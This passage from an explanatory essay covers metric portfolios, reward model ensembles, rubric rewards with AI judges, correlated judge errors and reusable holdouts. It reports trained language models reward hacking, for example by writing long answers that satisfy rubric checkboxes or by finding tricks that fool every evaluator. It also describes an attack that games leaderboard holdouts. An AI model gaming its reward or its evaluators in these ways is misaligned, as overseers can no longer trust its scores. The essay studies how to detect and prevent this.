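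They also prove that, when errors are normally distributed, the candidate with the highest average score out of *K* has a true value that is, on average, at most 2√(2*v* ln *K*) below that of the best candidate, where *v* is the variance of the average error. Reducing *v* from 1 to 0.2 cuts this limit by more than half, while searching a million candidates instead of 1,000 raises it by 41 per cent.

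The company cannot detect shared errors by watching how often its metrics disagree. If all five metrics give a page 8 out of 10, the page may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every metric overrates it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so the company needs evidence from outside the portfolio, such as an engineer's review, to tell them apart.

### Rules for combining scores

An optimiser needs a rule for turning several scores into a decision, and the rule matters as much as the metrics. Suppose the agent proposes four changes, each scored out of 10.

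| Change | Speed | Satisfaction | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store pages for a day | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Compress the photos | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Load fewer photos | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Replace the search engine with a simple loop | 3 | 3 | 7 |

A *weighted sum* with equal weights selects the stored pages, which score 20 points, because their speed makes up for their poor readability. An optimiser of a weighted sum will raise whichever metric is easiest to raise, even if the others fall.

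The metric with the most influence need not have the largest weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies GRPO, a popular training method in which a model writes a group of answers and learns from how far each one's total reward is above or below the group average. The paper proves that rewards that vary more have more influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

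They then trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one example it rephrased the English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Across the test set, an AI judge preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 36 per cent of the time. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation before adding them raised this to 69 per cent. The problem was less severe elsewhere, and two other models trained on the plain sum beat their untrained versions.

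*GDPO* (2026) identifies a related fault in GRPO, which adds up each answer's rewards and then rescales the totals within each group. Suppose a model writes two answers, and one meets neither of two goals. The other answer gets the same credit whether it meets one goal or both. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them fixes this, but it also gives every metric a similar influence, including one that varies mostly because of noise.

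Instead of trading off every metric, the company can set a *constraint* on some of them. It maximises speed but rejects any change that takes satisfaction or readability below 5, which makes these two *guardrail metrics*. The winner is now "load fewer photos", which scores exactly 5 on both. This is typical, because the optimiser can exchange any margin above a guardrail for speed. Guardrails set relative to the current version are especially weak. If each change may reduce satisfaction by 1 per cent, 40 changes in a row can reduce it by a third, so the company should compare every change with the original site.

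Ranking changes by their *minimum* score selects the compressed photos, whose lowest score is 6. The optimiser can no longer sacrifice one metric for another, but improving any metric except the lowest doesn't raise the combined score. If one metric is always lower than the rest, perhaps only because of its scale, it becomes the only target.

With a *Pareto front*, the company discards a change only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It does not choose a winner among the rest. All four changes remain here, including the simple loop, which is slow and unpopular but has the most readable code. The share of candidates on the front grows quickly as metrics are added. If 1,000 candidates have independent random scores, about 29 are on the front with three metrics, 157 with five and 765 with ten. An optimiser can therefore keep a bad candidate on the front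 by making it exceptional on one trivial metric.

In a *lexical order*, the second metric counts only when candidates tie on the first. If readability comes first, the simple loop wins. This rule makes sense when the first metric is pass or fail, as with a security test. When the first metric is a precise number, exact ties are rare, so a tiny or accidental gain on it can outweigh any loss on the other metrics.

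AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, supports several of these options. In Google Cloud's documentation, *Multi-objective optimization* illustrates them with a shop that wants to keep products in stock without holding too much inventory. The user can combine availability and inventory into a weighted score, maximise availability with a large penalty for exceeding an inventory budget, or supply the two as separate metrics. With separate metrics, AlphaEvolve tracks a Pareto front and also keeps the best program for each metric.

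The documentation recommends no more than three to five separate metrics. With more, almost every program is best on at least one, and the search spends most of its time improving programs that do well on trivial or noisy metrics. The documentation also reports that supplying separate scores for five benchmarks can lead to overfitting on some of them, and that supplying only the total worked better on new benchmarks. Giving the optimiser more detail therefore does not always help, although people reviewing the results may still want to see the individual scores.

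### When one task is hard to measure

All these rules need a number for each thing that matters. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what to do when one is missing. It gives the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, but teachers also encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Paying more for test scores makes teachers put more effort into basic skills and less into what the tests miss.

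In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-level thinking (task 2). Only the first is measurable, and the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much more burdensome work on one task makes the other. In the term *rσ*², *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk (not a correlation here) and *σ*² is the noise in the test.

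Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so *σ*² is zero, and *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't interfere with each other (*C*₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is 1, the full value of the teaching. If *C*₁₂ is 0.5, interference alone lowers the best bonus to 0.5. If higher-level thinking is also twice as valuable (*B*₂ = 2), the best bonus is zero. The bonus should be larger than 1 only if the tasks help each other (*C*₁₂ < 0).

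Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result about a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a job done with no care is worthless. If the two tasks compete for the same effort, any bonus for speed makes the builder put all his effort into speed. The best contract is a fixed wage, provided he is willing to do some work without a bonus. This might explain why managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees, who also benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, kept at least 90 per cent of sales. Other explanations may fit too.

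Unlike the builder, the booking agent has no willingness to do good work unprompted. Without a score, it would have no basis for keeping or discarding candidates. The closest equivalent to weaker pay is to select less strongly on speed, for example by trying fewer candidates.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies transfer more easily. They recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so the company could let the agent compress photos and leave the design of the booking system to engineers. They also show that restricting what a worker may do can substitute for rewarding the right behaviour, so the company could forbid the agent from editing the code that handles payments. Manheim suggests adding a measure of what is missing, even a crude one. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't count. Recording the hours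 spent on art would reduce the pressure to cut it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Experiments with reward models have tested whether several imperfect measures resist optimisation better than one. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the 2022 OpenAI experiment with open models. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. In some runs they mislabelled 25 per cent of the data to imitate disagreement among human raters.

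The study compared three rules for combining the five reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between them. The last two penalise answers on which the reward models disagree. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. The mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not.

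Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and its final performance was noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences rather than a gold model's labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models by fine-tuning it with different seeds. For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

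Combining reward models worked better when they differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In a summarisation task, one or more reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model then scored the pick against an ordinary summary. The pick scored higher 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 per cent with five that also differed in pretraining. Taking the minimum of the models' scores, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, was generally worse than taking the mean.

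Some errors remained even with the most varied ensembles. When the researchers trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to about 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the reward models in each ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so no way of combining the scores could have prevented them.

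Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way. The gold measure may also explain why their results differ from those of Coste and colleagues, whose gold model supplied the labels, so any bias in its preferences counted as correct. Human data, by contrast, may contain a slight preference for longer summaries that every reward model learns and exaggerates.

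### What recent experiments add

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves why averaging proxies helps. Gains on a proxy carry over to the gold reward if the two are close enough on the original model's answers, and averaging brings them closer. Averaging does not remove errors that the proxies share.

Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five automatic judges on school mathematics problems, where the right answer is known. Each panel chose from up to 32 answers by a small language model. On average, the full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Five alternatives to the plain mean of the judges' scores, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, produced no detectable improvement. Using the mean, the full panel picked a correct answer to only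 10 per cent of the test problems, although the 32 candidates included one for about 37 per cent. The language model solved only 3 per cent of problems on a typical attempt, so these comparisons are weak evidence about stronger models.

Errors that evaluators share matter more when training lasts longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the combined verdicts of several other models. Its reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. But late in training, as with a single evaluator, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell while the reward kept rising. The model had apparently found tricks that worked on all the evaluators.

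Developers often add a metric to correct a known fault, and this can create a new fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a reward that subtracted points for every extra word fragment, to counter the usual preference for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, although its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the length penalty did not cause these changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which added a reward for users' approval, may be another example.

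Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether such a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. The difference appears only in what the model produces after optimisation. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened. They recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward, then checking for changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

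### Letting a metric stop counting

Most of these methods keep rewarding a metric however high it gets. The company could instead reward page speed only until pages load in one second, so that the agent gains nothing by storing old prices to save another tenth of a second. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this idea for training language models.

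The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score was an average of other automatic scores for text quality and diversity. When they trained the model on either reward alone, the gold score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at that peak its *proxy point*.

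The best level for one reward depends on the level of the other. If the two are correlated, training on the first also moves the second, so the peak found for the first alone reflects the level the second had reached. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of both rewards and found its highest point. The reward levels at that point differed from the two separate peaks, and using the joint levels as targets gave better results. They studied only one pair of rewards, so their experiment does not show how the best levels shift as the correlation changes.

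Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting version while requiring each reward to reach its target. Each reward has a weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, that adjusts during training, so nobody has to choose fixed weights in advance. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while the reward is above it. It can become negative, which trains the model to bring the reward back down.

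This outperformed ordinary training with fixed weights and remained more stable when the researchers trained for three times as long. Results were worse when the targets were 10 per cent too high or too low, so the method depends on finding the right levels. Finding them took ten training runs and repeated use of the gold measure, though a variant searched for them within a single longer run. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing with more than two rewards. The booking company's engineers would also have to spend time finding the level at which more speed stops helping.

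### The costs of a portfolio

Each extra metric requires another judgement about how much weight to give it. In the example of four changes, doubling the weight on readability puts the compressed photos first, with 25 points to 24 for the stored pages. The choice of units can also change the result by accident, since load times vary a thousand times as much in milliseconds as in seconds. Dividing each metric by its standard deviation removes the effect of units, but someone still has to decide how much weight readability should get.

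More guardrails also mean more false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless change, and the errors are independent, ten guardrails will flag about 40 per cent of harmless changes. Lowering each guardrail's false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent reduces the combined rate to about 5 per cent, but the guardrails will then miss more harmful changes. Independent errors make averaging effective, but they make this problem worse, because correlated guardrails tend to flag the same harmless changes.

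The opposite mistake is to accept any change that clearly improves at least one metric. If a useless change has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to improve any given metric, it has a 22 per cent chance of passing when there are ten independent metrics. Out of 600 useless changes, about 134 would pass.

The same thing happens when people decide which metric mattered after seeing the results. Manheim warns that managers who can apply metrics selectively may use them to justify decisions they made for other reasons. He also sees an advantage in choosing a metric after the work is done, because nobody can game a metric that doesn't exist yet. The company can avoid most of the risk by writing down its metrics, weights and guardrails before the overnight run, and treating any improvement on a metric outside that list as a reason to run a new test.

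## Rubrics and panels of AI judges as the reward

Developers can also apply the idea of a portfolio to a single answer. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer, often written for one question. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Developers can then use reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks with no test suite or answer key, such as giving medical advice and writing essays.

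### From criteria to a score

Suppose the booking company trains a chatbot to answer customers. A customer whose airline has cancelled her flight asks whether she can get a refund for tonight's hotel. Her rate is non-refundable, but the hotel usually waives the charge for guests who phone before 6 p.m. The company's rubric has six criteria, and the last has a negative weight because it describes something the answer should not do. The judge gives these verdicts on two possible answers.

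| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to phone the hotel before 6 p.m. | 4 | Yes | No |
| Says that the rate is non-refundable | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to claim on travel insurance | 2 | No | Yes |
| Offers to find a room for another night | 2 | No | Yes |
| Expresses sympathy | 1 | No | Yes |
| Promises a refund | −4 | No | No |

A common formula, the weighted sum, adds the weights of the positive criteria the answer meets to the weights (ignoring the minus sign) of the negative criteria it avoids, then divides by the total weight, which is 16 here. The short answer scores (4 + 3 + 4)/16, or 0.69. The long answer scores (3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4)/16, or 0.75, so training would favour it even though the customer would miss the deadline.

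### What rubrics have improved

A rubric's main advantage over a single mark out of ten is that people can read it. Engineers can see which criterion an answer failed and rewrite bad criteria, whereas a single mark may favour long or polished answers without anyone noticing why.

Rubric training has also produced clear gains in some domains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter models, one for each domain, trained on weighted sums. Scores rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on a writing benchmark, from 51.8 to 62.9 on research questions, from 12.9 to 17.3 on general dialogue and from 26.1 to 31.9 on medical questions.

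Two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, then compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. In writing, both preferred the untrained model in at most about 1 per cent of comparisons. In dialogue, one judge preferred it in 24 per cent and the other in 45 per cent. In science they disagreed sharply, with one preferring it in 1 per cent and the other in 90 per cent. In medicine both usually preferred the untrained model, in 66 and 94 per cent of comparisons, even though its benchmark score was lower.

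The evidence for rubrics is therefore strongest for writing tasks. But these comparisons are with an untrained model, so they don't show whether a rubric works better than a single overall score.

### One judge for training, three for checking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how a model exploits its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each run, a single judge supplied the reward, either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

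Every 25 training steps, a panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so it could serve as a gold measure.

At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If a model gains credit for criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40 per cent.

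| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Medical models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points. On HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the smallest model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, its final score was 0.316.

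The errors that remained under the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a 0–100 agreement scale that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80. The panel members were no closer to the experts than the judge they were checking, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. It was roughly five points worse on ordinary answers, which looks small compared with the difference in exploitation rates after training.

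### How the judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 of these rejected credits into three types:

- In 36 per cent, the answer met only part of a criterion. A judge might credit "phone the hotel before 6 p.m." when the answer mentions the phone call but not the deadline.
- In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. An answer that says "restrictions may apply" might get credit for saying that the rate is non-refundable.
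- In 29 per cent, the match was too loose, as when an answer mentions travel insurance and gets credit for explaining how to claim on it.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same. A panel may therefore not solve the problem, because a model that learns to only partly meet criteria might get credit from every judge.

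The proportions alone don't prove that this would happen. Two judges could be equally prone to crediting half-met criteria but do so on different answers. The panel had also, by definition, rejected all 53,447 credits. How much a panel would help depends on how often judges are wrong about the same answers.

### How often judges share errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority's choice counted as correct.

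All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of metrics, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

A majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of sentence pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points below the best model. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number of independent judges was also about two when the models chose between pairs of chatbot answers.

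More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels that had to pick the better of two answers. One panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. They were right 63 per cent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.2, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These models were right 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

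Choosing leading models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8.

But a more independent panel is not necessarily more accurate. The enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. It was more accurate only on a dataset about safety, where the leading models were right just 68.0 per cent of the time and the enlarged panel 71.3 per cent.

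Studies have also found shared errors among models that answer questions rather than judge answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models took a multiple-choice test. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best model's 90.5 per cent.

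Given these results, unanimous rejection by Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of leading models from three companies is probably weaker evidence than three independent opinions. The exploitation rate also leaves out any trick that fooled all three models, because such a trick would have counted as a real improvement.

### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that uses no other judge. The model in training first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are under the model with the rubric and without it. If ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability per token, the *self-internalisation gap* is

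gap = ℓ(without rubric) − ℓ(with rubric).

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

The gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 over the course of each run. It peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, so a team could use it to decide when to stop training. The training judge's score was no use for this because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

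Answers that a model writes while seeing the rubric make a good target because models follow a visible rubric well. On medical questions, the panel scored the untrained model's answers at 0.75 when the model saw the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. But if the rubric omits something important, the gap between answers written with and without it can close while the answers get worse.

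### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues' second result concerns such omissions. They compared the original medical model with the version trained under the strong judge on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent without it.

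The ratings given without the rubric suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Its answers became nearly three times as long over training.

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style. Only 9 per cent rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted material. It is easy to list what a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

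This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for it is correlational. On HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, as we would expect if the explanation were right.

The judges' instructions may also partly explain the size of the reversal. The judges without a rubric still had a list of qualities to rate, and they were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which probably helped the original model. No human graders took part in the comparison, and each training setup was run only once. However, the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also preferred the untrained medical model, which makes it less likely that the reversal was an accident of one experiment.

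### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. If the booking company's chatbot has learned to express sympathy in every answer, that habit then raises its score only when the sympathy criterion remains. All the answers to a question share the same reduced rubric, so their scores are still comparable, and the method needs no extra judging.

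They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the gold measure. Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising. The table shows average gold scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

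| Model | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

The largest gain in medicine, 3 points for the smaller model, disappeared in a second run with the same settings, which scored 23.1, level with no dropout. Almost every other figure comes from a single run, so the other medical gains could be due to chance. The science gains, of up to 7 points, are more convincing. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria, which Yang and colleagues tried only in medicine, was slightly worse than dropping none.

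Dropout slows the decline but barely raises the peak. The larger medical model's best gold score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. A team that could recognise the peak and stop training there would therefore gain little from dropout.

Rubrics also contain near-duplicate criteria. If two criteria cover the same thing and each is dropped 50 per cent of the time, both are dropped together only 25 per cent of the time. A variant called *block dropout* removes similar criteria together, and Yang and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six settings. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, where ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the earlier pair of runs.

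Neither version can repair an incomplete rubric, because a requirement that is missing from the full list is missing from every part of it.

### Combining the verdicts differently

The long answer about the hotel won because several minor criteria made up for the one that mattered. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether such compensation explains the decline in medicine. It reports two scores from an AI judge. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

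Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how different changes affected the reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

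Their remedy, *protocol-level rubrics* (ProRubric), sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. In the hotel example, the phone call, the non-refundable rate and the false promise could form one group with a weight of 11, and the other three criteria could form another with a weight of 5. The short answer would still score 0.69, but the long one would fall from 0.75 to 5/16, or 0.31.

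| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

These results are averages over three runs, so they are more reliable than most results on rubric training. Grouping the criteria helped even when their wording stayed the same, while shortening the answers hardly helped. But ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. It still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material still raises the reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

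Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal in medicine to what rubrics omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up scores. The table suggests that adding up scores accounts for over a third of the loss, so omissions could explain some of the rest.

A judge can read the whole checklist and give a single overall score, an approach that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had already compared with the weighted sum. This score did as well as ProRubric in medicine and beat the weighted sum in dialogue. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the single score and the methods that kept the original criteria separate or merely grouped them each recovered at most 3.2. Writing the criteria down therefore seems more valuable than adding up separate verdicts on them, although these comparisons don't include a judge that marks answers without a checklist.

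In medicine, imitation worked better than any of these rewards. A model trained to copy the example answers published with the rubrics scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. But its score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric's stayed at about 65.

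## Checks on data the optimiser has not seen

Because the exam questions were not used to train the medical model, they showed how imitation had made it worse. Keeping a holdout of unseen data or tests makes such checks routine and is the usual way to estimate generalisation.

### What a holdout estimates

Suppose the booking company's agent writes programs that predict whether a customer will cancel. The company holds back 1,000 past bookings, half of which ended in cancellation, and counts how many each program gets right.

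If a program is right about a share *p* of all bookings, its score on a holdout of *n* bookings will average *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a program that guesses and is right half the time, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points when *n* is about 1,000, so its score will usually fall between 47 and 53 per cent.

This estimate is valid only if the held-back bookings come from the same distribution as the bookings the program will face, and their answers did not influence the choice of program. The second condition fails once the company compares many programs on those bookings and keeps the best. If all 1,000 programs guess at random, the best will on average beat chance by 3.24 standard errors and appear to be 55 per cent accurate.

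That inflation grows slowly with the number of programs if the company fixes its list before seeing any scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of *k* scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). With 1,000 programs, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every score is within 7.3 points of the truth. With a million programs, the margin is only 9.4 points.

A holdout checks whether a score carries over to new cases, but a score on a bad metric can carry over fully. For example, the bigger save button would also raise the number of saved hotels among new customers.

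### How feedback spoils it

Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies when earlier scores influence later programs. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on machine-learning competitions, whose public leaderboards score each entry on hidden answers. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and takes the majority answer among them for each item.

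Each of those lists is right slightly more often than chance on the holdout, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists and 1,000 bookings, the combined list would score about 71 per cent on the holdout but still 50 per cent on new bookings.

An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst working with 20,000 cases, split equally into a training set and a holdout. Each case had a random yes/no label and 10,000 random attributes. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout and was large enough in both sets. She then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.

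The classifier scored over 63 per cent on both the training set and the holdout, when no classifier could truly do better than 50. The holdout was no longer a fair test because it had already been used to help choose the attributes, even though checking each attribute on it looks like good practice. Cross-validation, which repeats the analysis on different splits of the same data, would not have solved this.

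### A reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can study the training data freely, but to check a program she must submit it to the algorithm, which does the following:

1. It calculates the program's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it reports the training figure.
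3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout figure with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of about 4 points, a program that scores 70 per cent in training and 69 on the holdout gets the answer 70, so the analyst learns only that the program has not overfitted much. A program that scores 85 in training and 70 on the holdout might get the answer 70.6, and the budget shrinks.

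The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's record. If no single booking can noticeably change the answers, the analyst can't learn much about the quirks of those particular bookings.

Until the budget runs out, the answers are very likely to be within a chosen distance of the truth. The number of programs the analyst can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that can overfit grows only with roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the slower growth rate as a limitation. It matters for automated search because an agent that fits every program closely to the training data could soon use up the budget.

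The formal guarantee also requires a holdout of about 17 million cases to answer 1,000 queries to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. In their simulation, looser settings prevented overfitting with a holdout of 10,000. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

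### The Ladder

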